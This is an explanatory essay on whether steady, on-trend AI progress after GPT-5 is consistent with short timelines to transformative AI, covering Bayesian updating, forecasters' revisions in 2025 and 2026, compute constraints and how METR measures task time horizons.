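# Is ordinary near-term AI progress consistent with short timelines to transformative AI?

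## What short timelines and ordinary progress mean

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some advanced stage, usually the point at which it could do most of the intellectual work that people do or would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Some forecasters expect this within a few years, others not before the middle of the century. The short forecasts are hard to judge because AI has mostly improved in modest steps, and it is unclear whether progress would look like that only a few years before such a change.

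### The reception of GPT-5

Doubt about short timelines was high in the autumn of 2025. On 7 August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, the long-awaited successor to GPT-4 of March 2023. Its benchmark results were about what one would have predicted by extrapolating from earlier models. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5 scored 150.00, and the straight line that Epoch later fitted through the leading models of the period was at 150.07 on the release date.

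This close match should be discounted somewhat, because Epoch fitted the line with data from September 2026 that included GPT-5 and its successors. The match was therefore found in hindsight rather than predicted. GPT-5's score is a round number because Epoch chose the scale so that GPT-5 would score 150, as it explained in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. That choice doesn't affect the match, since a different scale would have moved the model and the line together.

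There is a real prediction for the other common measure, a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes with a stated reliability, usually 50% or 80%. In *GPT-5*, an assessment written at the model's release, Wildeford reported having forecast a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. The testing organisation METR then measured 2 hours 17 minutes. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's and that GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's, and that both gains fitted the long-term trend.

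Many people nonetheless saw GPT-5 as a failure. *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), published on the day of the release, described an industry-wide slowdown "from giant leaps to incremental gains". Wildeford summed up the view of the testers he trusted as "meh", and one of them, the mathematician Daniel Litt, noticed no improvement in mathematical work. By January 2026, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which follows AI closely, was describing a common story among journalists and academics that GPT-5 had shown AI progress had more or less stopped. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* rejected that story and blamed it on expectations.

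Epoch's scores suggest how expectations could have made GPT-5 disappointing. GPT-5 scored about 150 on the index, some 24 points above GPT-4 but only three above OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. People who had been using o3 therefore saw much less improvement than those who came straight from GPT-4. Wildeford thought OpenAI should have given the name GPT-5 to o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, and doing so would probably have disappointed fewer people. The launch also went badly. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the component that chose which version of GPT-5 should answer a question failed immediately, and OpenAI had to give paying users their older models back.

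People inside the field had better reasons for gloom than a botched launch. They had hoped that training models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, would also make them good at messier work. According to 80,000 Hours, this mostly did not happen in 2025, when the models became much better at mathematics and code but still could not be trusted to book a flight. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" that October and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer coding agents, he reversed that view completely. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin's review of the change in mood, opens with his reversal. Several prominent forecasters also moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

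Others reacted more calmly to the same months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) judged that progress on software tasks had been somewhat faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump. Wildeford thought GPT-5 was strong evidence against the idea that new training methods would make 2025 a year of extremely rapid gains, but otherwise saw no reason to change a median date of 2033 for human-level AI. So a year in which the main measures stayed on trend left some observers' views unchanged and persuaded many more that human-level AI was a long way off.

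### What the forecasts are about

Part of the confusion is over two milestones, transformative AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. It is defined by its effects, not by how it works or which tasks it can do. AGI means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. The two could arrive years apart. A very capable system might change little while companies and governments worked out how to use it. It is also possible that a system with large gaps in its abilities would transform the world, if it were good enough at scientific research.

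People also disagree about what counts as AGI. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, counted only programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human. That is a very high bar, since "any human" includes the best specialist in every field. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in two to three years. Hassabis speaks of human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers the term "human-level AI" because it is vague enough to make people ask what it covers, whereas "AGI" sounds exact but means different things to different experts.

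The meaning of "short" has also changed. According to Toner, before ChatGPT, people with short timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years, and their opponents saw no sign that it would come within thirty. One 2016 essay took 8,500 words to defend the claim that the chance of advanced AI by 2036 was greater than 10%. Today much of the field considers a ten-year forecast cautious, and "short timelines" means roughly a large probability of transformative AI within about five years of the forecast. Someone who puts that probability at 40% has short timelines but still thinks transformative AI probably won't arrive in those five years.

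### The likeliest year and the median year

Forecasters often boil a whole spread of probabilities down to one date, and two different dates go by the name of "the forecast". The mode is the single most likely year of arrival. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the milestone has been reached. An invented forecast shows how far apart they can be:

| Year after the forecast | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
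|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 15% | 30% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 8% | 48% |
| 6 | 7% | 55% |
| 7 | 6% | 61% |
| 8 | 5% | 66% |
| 9 | 4% | 70% |
| 10 | 4% | 74% |
| Later, or never | 26% | – |

The mode is year 3, since every other year has less than 15%. The running total passes 50% during year 6, so the median is three years after the mode. Forecasts of new technology tend to have this lopsided shape because the milestone cannot arrive before the forecast date, while delays can last for decades. This forecaster could name year 3 as the most likely year and still give a 70% chance that the milestone will not arrive by the end of year 3.

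Newspapers have confused the most likely year in a forecast, its mode, with its median. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and improves itself very quickly. That year was a mode, and two of the scenario's writers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had later medians for AGI at the time, 2028 and 2031. When the group published a new model some months later, the Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old mode with the new model's central estimate, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Both writers had moved their dates later, but the comparison exaggerated the change because part of it came from switching statistics.

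### Three kinds of ordinary progress

People who call a period of AI progress ordinary can mean that the measurements stayed on trend, that users found new models unimpressive, or that nothing much happened in the economy, with no jump in output and no wave of redundancies that anyone could trace to AI. Any one of these can easily be true without the others, and much of the argument about 2025 went wrong because people switched between them.

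The summer of 2025 was fairly ordinary in all three senses, with some qualifications. GPT-5 was on trend, but the trend was steep. Epoch found that the leading models gained about 6 points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and about 14 a year afterwards. Extending the older trend to August 2025 gives a score of roughly 138. GPT-5 scored some twelve points higher, which puts it nearly two years ahead at the old pace. Whether a model is "on trend" therefore depends on how far back the trend goes, and a year can look uneventful only because people have got used to faster progress.

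Impressions of a model depend on who is using it. Wildeford reported that expert testers were unimpressed by GPT-5, but he thought it a clear gain for the great majority who use ChatGPT for free, because it was faster, simpler to use and less likely to make up facts. Impressions can also improve much more than benchmark scores do. Wiblin calls Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late November 2025, the key breakthrough behind that winter's change of mood, when many programmers decided they could finally leave an AI agent to work alone on a sizeable project. Yet it scored 149.97 on Epoch's index, level with GPT-5 and about four points below the trend line for that week. An average over dozens of benchmarks can easily miss a gain concentrated in one kind of work. Programmers may also have responded to a threshold in reliability. In a February 2026 update, 80,000 Hours suggested that a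 tool that fails slightly less often each month eventually becomes worth using, and many people then adopt it at once, even though it has improved no faster than before.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel observed in 2025 that models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predicted, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predicted. AI companies' sales fit this only partly. A group of forecasters with fairly high expectations of AI had predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together reach annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025. The real figure, according to 80,000 Hours, was about $30 billion. That was very rapid growth for the companies, but it amounts to only about 0.1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, too little to show in national statistics.

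### How far apart present forecasts are

Forecasters disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. In an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg gave even odds that AI would reach minimal AGI, the first stage, by 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much later dates from a survey conducted in April and May of that year. The median expert gave 2050 for AGI, and the median superforecaster, meaning someone with an exceptional record of predicting geopolitical events, gave 2047.

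These dates are for different milestones. According to The Decoder, Legg's minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. The panel's AGI has to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each, and cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. Falling short in a single occupation would be enough to delay the date. The institute also asked when most of its panellists would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it first exists.

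The panel's dates also assume that AGI in this sense arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the panel's probabilities by 80% gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians that may come from different people.

Definitions explain only part of the gap. In the same interview, Legg expected full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought including new scientific theories, three to six years after the minimal kind. If the minimal kind came by 2028, full AGI would follow between about 2031 and 2034. The panel's experts gave only a 25% chance of their AGI by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. So Legg and the panel also disagree about the speed of progress, by a decade or more.

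The panel's short-range forecasts suggest that its experts may underestimate the pace of AI progress. Their median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that most forecasts of the previous eighteen months also underestimated progress, with superforecasters and the general public furthest behind. Experts who underestimate progress on software tasks in 2026 may still be right about the full range of occupations in 2050, where the hard part may be work that no benchmark measures.

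The panel's median date for AGI is 2050, but its experts think AI may transform society sooner. Asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, they gave on average a 24% chance that it would rank with agriculture, as a "technology of the millennium", and a further 11% chance that it would rank with the rise of humans. Together, these give about a one-in-three chance of an effect at least as large as that of transformative AI within fourteen years.

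With forecasts this far apart, three questions matter more than choosing a date. The first is whether steady, on-trend improvement is what the last years before transformative AI would look like, or whether it counts against short timelines. The second is which signs would distinguish a short path from a long one early enough for people to act on them. The third is how to plan while forecasters still disagree, since laws, safety research and careers take years to produce results and the people responsible for them cannot wait for agreement.

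## How much a quiet year should change a forecast

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for changing a forecast after a year's events, and it is simplest to use with odds. A probability of 25% equals odds of 1 to 3, or 0.33. To update, a forecaster multiplies the old odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of what happened if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true:

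new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under short timelines ÷ probability of the evidence under long timelines)

Suppose someone thinks short and long timelines are equally likely. Suppose also that a year of on-trend progress has a 60% chance of happening if timelines are short and an 80% chance if they are long. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so an on-trend year lowers the odds of short timelines from 1 to 0.75, and their probability from 50% to 43%.

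That year was consistent with short timelines, because it was more likely than not if timelines are short. It was still evidence against them, because it was even more likely if timelines are long. People often fail to distinguish evidence that is consistent with short timelines from evidence that favours them. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working on AI governance for the US government, wrote that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends", and Wiblin quotes the remark with approval. Taken literally, it is a weak claim, since trends can be consistent with short timelines and still favour long ones. There had once been strong quantitative signs that transformative AI was not coming soon, and Christiano's worry was that there no longer were.

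### What the passing of a year removes

If a forecaster learns only that transformative AI didn't arrive in a given year, they should remove just the probability they had placed on that year. The invented forecast in the previous section's table put 5% on the first year and 48% on the first five years. If transformative AI doesn't arrive in the first year, the forecaster removes the 5% and scales up the remaining probabilities to total 100%. The chance of arrival by the end of year 5 falls from 48% to 45%, and the median stays in year 6.

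After a quiet year, the chance of arrival within the *next* five years rises from 48% to 53%, because the window drops an unlikely year and gains a likelier one. After three years without the milestone, it is still 51%, although the median has moved to year 8. So a forecaster can give "about even odds within five years" for several years in a row without being inconsistent, as long as the forecast dates move later.

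Even forecasters with very short timelines put little probability on any single year. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo gave about a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026. If 2026 passes without that happening, each later year becomes only about a tenth more likely than before.

A larger revision has to come from how well each hypothesis predicted the rate of progress. This requires more than two hypotheses, because transformative AI could be far off either because progress stalls or because it continues steadily towards a distant goal. The numbers below are invented, and the last two columns give the chance of transformative AI by fixed dates four and ten years ahead.

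| Hypothesis | Probability before the year | Chance of an on-trend year | Probability after an on-trend year | Arrival within 4 years | Arrival within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | 25% | 30% | 14% | 70% | 90% |
| Steady progress | 45% | 80% | 69% | 10% | 60% |
| Stall | 30% | 30% | 17% | 2% | 15% |

An on-trend year is evidence against both the surge and the stall. The overall chance of transformative AI within four years falls from 23% to 17%, because most of it depended on a surge. The chance within ten years rises slightly, from 54% to 57%, because steady progress produces transformative AI by then more often than not. Whether a quiet year lengthens a forecast therefore depends on the date being forecast and on how much the forecaster had relied on a surge.

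### Greenblatt's revision of August 2025

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a forecast revision with enough numbers to analyse this way. The forecast is for full automation of AI research and development (R&D), meaning that an AI company could dismiss all its human researchers and slow down very little. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave this about a 25% chance by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. In August, shortly after GPT-5 came out, Greenblatt lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%.

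Over the same eight months, the odds for 2029 fell by nearly half, from 0.33 to 0.18, while the odds for 2033 fell by less than a fifth, from 1 to 0.82.

The two dates overlap, since anything that happens by 2029 has also happened by 2033, and separating the periods makes the pattern clearer:

| Period of arrival | Start of 2025 | August 2025 | New ÷ old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
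| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

The last column shows how well each period fits with what Greenblatt learned. The forecast changed as if the evidence were twice as probable with arrival in 2029–2032 as with arrival before 2029. Rounding could explain the small gain in the middle period, but not the loss before 2029. The passing of time can't explain much of that loss either. Even if Greenblatt had put 2% on full automation during those eight months, ruling that out would only have lowered the 25% to 23.5%.

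The main reason for the change was that AI progress didn't surge in 2025. Greenblatt had found the arguments for very fast progress that year fairly compelling. AI companies were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. If that had gone very well, the best models might have had a 50% time horizon of more than eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. Time horizons had still doubled faster in 2025 than before, about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 over the longer run. But Greenblatt suspected that they had jumped once, with the release of o3, and had grown at roughly the older pace since.

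Greenblatt then estimated how long the remaining steps would take. He expected time horizons to double about every 170 days, which would bring models to an 80% time horizon of one month in about four years, around August 2029. Reaching it by the start of 2028 would require doublings every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. Models with a one-month horizon on benchmark tasks would still not have automated research engineering, the work of building and running experiments, and his median estimate for closing that gap was about two years. Automating the rest of AI research might take another three to eighteen months. Together, these estimates give a date between late 2031 and early 2033. The true median should be somewhat later than this sum, because each step could run late by far more than it could finish early, so a 45% chance by the start of 2033 fits the reasoning well.

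Kokotajlo agreed with the direction of this argument but had a median around the end of 2029. He and Greenblatt disagreed about how soon the doublings might speed up. Kokotajlo put a 35% chance on the doublings averaging twice as fast as Greenblatt's 170 days before models reached the one-month mark, while Greenblatt put it at 10% or 15%. Kokotajlo also expected a shorter gap between long benchmark tasks and real automation. Measurements from 2025 couldn't settle either point.

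Greenblatt also saw a case for raising the 2033 figure. Another year on a fast trend made it less likely that AI had levelled off soon after GPT-4, as with the "stall" row in the invented table, and gave more reason to extend the trend into the early 2030s. But he had thought a surge quite plausible, and not seeing one mattered more to him than the added confidence in the trend. Someone who had never expected a surge could have raised the 2033 figure after the same year.

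### The reversal of April 2026

Eight months later, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little below 30% (SWE means software engineering). A footnote gives perhaps 26% for full automation and 30% for a weaker milestone he calls parity. At parity, a company would do better to dismiss all its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. Going from 15% to 26% multiplies the odds by 2.0, which almost exactly reverses his cut by a factor of 0.53 the previous August.

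His estimate was roughly back to the 25% he gave in January 2025, though less than three years remained instead of four. His median for parity was now early 2031.

The change began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2, both from late 2025, which were much better than he had expected. He didn't think that proved much, since some models are bound to beat expectations, but then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations too. Several modest surprises can together change a forecast a lot. For example, two observations with likelihood ratios of 1.4 almost double the odds, provided the second doesn't just repeat the evidence from the first.

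Greenblatt had also seen AI finish software projects that would take people months or years. Claude, working almost entirely by itself, had written a C compiler, which turns C code into instructions a computer can run. In Greenblatt's own tests, AI agents did what he judged to be three to twelve months of useful work on each of two large projects, after he spent an hour or two writing guidance. The code was poor, but the agents could test it and keep fixing what failed.

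Greenblatt had expected the 50% time horizon on tasks that are easy and cheap to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. It now looked about twenty times as long, and he thought more than a hundred times was plausible. Each doubling on these tasks also seemed to take less time than the last, which he had not expected to see on any tasks until somewhat later.

But most AI research is not easy and cheap to check, because experiments use a lot of computing power and someone has to decide which are worth running. When Greenblatt gave the agents a hard problem in AI R&D, they made as much progress as a strong human professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were bad at finding good ideas and choosing between them, and he thought this judgement was improving much more slowly than their coding. That is why the dramatic results in software raised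 his forecast only to 26%.

He described his figures as unstable and had changed some of them noticeably in a week of further thought, so a difference of two or three percentage points between his forecasts probably means very little. The doubling in the odds is more informative because he could link it to mistakes he had made.

### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Other forecasts also moved later and then earlier again. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system moved from July 2031 to November 2033 during 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. The date was six and a half years away at the start of the year and almost eight at the end. Most of this 28-month shift came from forecasters changing their view of the years ahead, because ruling out 2025 would have had only a small effect. If they had put 5% on 2025, ruling it out would have moved the median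 to the old 52.5% point, which was probably only months later.

Metaculus's forecast moved later in 2025, then earlier again in 2026. The median is now 8 November 2030, eight months earlier than at the start of 2025. The middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036, so the 2025 shift was only about a quarter as long as that range.

The AI Futures Project lengthened its forecast in 2025 because it revised its model and estimates, not because the year was disappointing. The forecast concerns the Automated Coder, an AI so good at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it, and a similar, stronger milestone called the superhuman coder. *AI Futures Model* (2025), released that December, put the median for full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's April model had. Taking the difference as five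 years, the group attributed about two years to a smaller effect of AI on AI research, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns and partly because it had a bug. It attributed one year each to slower expected growth in computing power and staff, to counting the computing power that experiments need, and to changes in other estimates.

Only 0.6 of those five years came from seeing time horizons grow more slowly than the old model had assumed. The rest came from better modelling, which could have happened however fast AI was improving. The group members' published views also moved much less than the model's output, because Lifland had distrusted the April model and set his own median later.

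In 2026 the dates moved earlier, as the group's medians for the Automated Coder show:

| Forecaster | December 2025 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Lifland | early 2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The April change was based much more on observation. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that new models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and that METR's revised measurements made the trend even faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. After seeing Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. That change came from his impression of one model, and at a doubling every four months, it alone brings the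 date forward by about six months.

By August the changes were small. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines. They were also somewhat more confident in them, because extrapolating time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up of coding gave similar dates. They stated for the first time that their forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down, so the August dates aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

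The group's forecasts shifted less in 2025 and 2026 than they had in earlier years. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median for AGI fell by 29 years, from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in mid-2022 and 2031 by April 2025. By January 2026 it had risen by four years, to 2035.

### Were the 2025 revisions mistakes?

AI improved faster in 2026 than most people who lengthened their timelines had expected, but whether their forecasts were reasonable depends on what they knew when they made them.

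AI progress sped up in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, and in early 2025 no one outside the AI companies could tell whether the new pace would last. Todd admits he often placed his forecasts about halfway between the faster trend and the older one. That was a sensible response to the uncertainty, but it meant the forecasts would be wrong whichever trend continued, and AI stayed on the faster one.

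Greenblatt's August revision passes the test. He had said what a surge would look like, it hadn't come, and he cut the forecast that depended on it. But his timing was unlucky. Time horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year by August, but he later put the figure for all of 2025 at about 107 days. This is close to the 96-day doubling time that he had thought very fast automation would require and had considered unlikely. Someone who waited until December to judge the year would have had less reason to revise the forecast.

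Some of the reasons people gave for pessimism turned out to be weak. In January 2026, 80,000 Hours attributed more than two-thirds of reasoning models' improvement to giving them longer to think. If that were right, the gains would soon become too expensive to repeat, because companies pay for thinking time on every question. By July, Wiblin had largely withdrawn the argument, after a Redwood Research analysis found that using AI to complete METR's tasks still cost around 3% as much as human labour, even as the tasks got longer. The models were thinking for longer mainly because they were doing bigger tasks.

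A related argument started from Toby Ord's estimate that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as earlier training had. 80,000 Hours later noted that the estimate relied on limited data from the first reasoning models. Some researchers also objected that efficiency was the wrong measure, since reinforcement learning had let models do tasks they had always failed before.

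Other reasons were sound but led to a wrong prediction. Greenblatt thought 2025 had benefited from easy gains in reinforcement learning and expected 2026 to be a bit slower. Kokotajlo also thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not, because reinforcement learning would soon take up most of the computing power used in training and could then no longer grow as fast. These limits are real. 80,000 Hours had pointed out that AI companies usually find something new to scale up when an old method runs into diminishing returns, but nobody could have known in 2025 that they would do so again in time.

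One pessimistic observation that has held up is that training on mathematics and code did not by itself make models good at messy work. When agents improved at such work at the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours attributed the improvement to Anthropic training them specifically for it. In July 2026 Wiblin still counted the poor results of AI-run shops as evidence for longer timelines, though he judged that the year's evidence overall had brought his own forecast about a year closer.

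GPT-5 alone was nowhere near enough evidence to conclude, as some people did in August 2025, that advanced AI was decades away. Moving from a 50% chance of short timelines to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of one to nine. Even if an on-trend release was certain under long timelines, it would need to have had at most an 11% chance under short ones. Hardly anyone with short timelines had predicted that an on-trend release was that unlikely. Greenblatt, who had taken the possibility of a surge more seriously than most, changed his odds by less than a factor of two.

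80,000 Hours suspects that people overreacted both in the calm of autumn 2025 and in the excitement of the following February. That seems likely, but a forecast that goes down and comes back up isn't necessarily a sign of bad reasoning, because the evidence can point one way in August and the other in February.

### Why the chance may peak between 2028 and 2032

A quiet year should lower the forecast probability more if the milestone had a high chance of arriving that year. There are reasons to think this chance is highest from about 2028 to 2032 and falls afterwards.

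AI has improved quickly in part because the resources behind it have grown at a rate that can't last. According to Wiblin, the world's computing power is about tripling each year, while the number of machines that print the most advanced chips grows by only about 20%. AI companies can increase their computing power faster than chip-making grows for a time by taking chips, memory, electricity and engineers that used to go elsewhere, but eventually there is little left to take. 80,000 Hours expects AI to be using a huge fraction of all four by 2032 if current growth continues. Money may run short too, since the next step up could be a single model that costs $1 trillion or even $10 trillion to train. Investors would hesitate to pay that unless AI had already shown it could replace human labour on a large scale.

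Slower growth in computing power should lower the chance of reaching transformative AI in any given year. Suppose nobody knows how much computing power it needs, and each further doubling is equally likely to be the one that suffices. The chance of success in a year then depends on how many doublings happen that year. If computing power triples in a year, that is about 1.6 doublings. If growth slowed to a hypothetical 40% a year, there would be about half a doubling, and the yearly chance would fall by more than two-thirds. Better algorithms would still help, but researchers find them by running experiments on the same scarce chips, so that progress could slow too.

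The chance of transformative AI arriving in a given year is also lower in the years just ahead, because current systems still need to improve first. In July 2026 Wiblin said he would be shocked by fully automated AI R&D in 2026, could imagine it in 2027 and found it plausible in 2028. The yearly chance therefore rises as AI improves, peaks, and then falls as resources tighten.

Lifland's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder has this lopsided shape. He gave a 10% chance of arrival by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The probability rises by 40 percentage points in the first interval, which lasts about two and a half years, or roughly 15 points a year. It takes almost 41 years to rise by the next 40, an average of one point a year. Scarce resources and doubts about whether present methods can work at all must each account for part of that long tail.

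Forecasters differ on when growth in computing power will slow. Greenblatt's estimates in August 2025 and April 2026 both implied a slowdown around 2029, and he already saw signs of trouble in the supply of memory chips. Wiblin expects the slowdown by about 2030. It might never happen in the way they fear if AI first speeds up research or earns very large revenues, leading to more investment and better chips.

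If the window is real, quiet years will matter more as time goes on. An uneventful 2027 would remove little probability from most short forecasts, but an uneventful 2031 would remove a lot and leave the rest spread thinly over later decades of slower progress. A forecaster could then become less certain of the date despite having more evidence. When a reader asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast, the AI Futures Project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for longer timelines might widen it for this reason.

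### The objection that short timelines fit any evidence

Critics can fairly complain that people with short timelines treat a fast year as evidence that AI is accelerating and a slow year as evidence that it is on the steady path they expected. If no rate of progress could count against a view, the view makes no prediction about progress, and progress can't support it.

But a forecast can allow several outcomes without predicting them all equally. Before the year begins, a forecaster's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So anyone who would have raised the chance of short timelines after a fast year must lower it after a year that wasn't fast. Suppose Greenblatt had given a surge in 2025 a 20% chance, and would have gone from 25% to 60% for 2029 if it had come. The surge would account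 for 12 of the 25 percentage points. The other 13 would have to come from the 80% of cases without a surge, so the probability in those cases would have to be about 16%. These numbers are invented, but the result is close to Greenblatt's actual 15%.

The leading short-timeline forecasters lengthened their timelines in 2025, and some have said what would make them do so again. Kokotajlo, for instance, wrote in December 2025 that he would treat AI revenue only doubling in 2026 as evidence for longer timelines. A sufficiently definite prediction can also be proven wrong outright. Anthropic has predicted extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* Greenblatt expects events to have clearly falsified this by mid-2027.

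Predicted dates also don't always recede as fast as the calendar advances. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030 in November 2020 and, after being as early as 2027 in between, was December 2030 in January 2026. If he had postponed it by a year every year, it would have reached 2035. Instead, his expected wait halved, from about ten years to about five.

The complaint is fair when it is aimed at people who only ever say that the latest year was consistent with short timelines. They also need to say how probable such a year was if timelines are short, and how probable it was if they are not. For a year of steady progress, the first probability depends largely on how far the trend still has to go to reach transformative AI.

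## How steady growth can reach a distant threshold soon

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals can be far below a target and still reach it within a few years. The time this takes depends on its present level, its doubling time and the target. Forecasters usually take the level and the doubling time from METR's time horizons, so their forecasts depend on how METR measures them.

### How METR measures a time horizon

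*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as spotting which of four file names belongs to a shell script, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run thirty times faster. A computer can score all the tasks.

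Skilled professionals then attempted most of the tasks, spending 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded at it. (The average is a geometric mean, which keeps one very slow person from dominating.) For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the time themselves. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

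chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success. For the models in the paper, it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.86.

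A 16-hour horizon describes how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's measured horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

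### From seven months to about four

In its first result, from March 2025, METR found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. GPT-2's horizon was about two seconds. OpenAI's o3, which METR added to the paper soon afterwards, reached about 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings in six years. With o3 included, the doubling time was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). But o3 was clearly above the fitted line, which suggested that progress had sped up since 2024.

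In January 2026, METR enlarged the task set and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these figures, in which the older task set also covers the models of 2025:

| | Original task set | January 2026 task set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
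| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of this faster pace came from the new tasks, not from changes in the models. The recalculation steepened the trend by lowering the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%, from about 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes. But even on the original tasks, horizons had doubled every 109 days since 2024, almost twice as fast as the long-run trend.

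The leading models then became too capable for the test to measure well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the set, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, at 16 hours or more, and warned that it could not reliably measure anything longer. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. The 16-hour figure is therefore better read as the test's limit than the model's.

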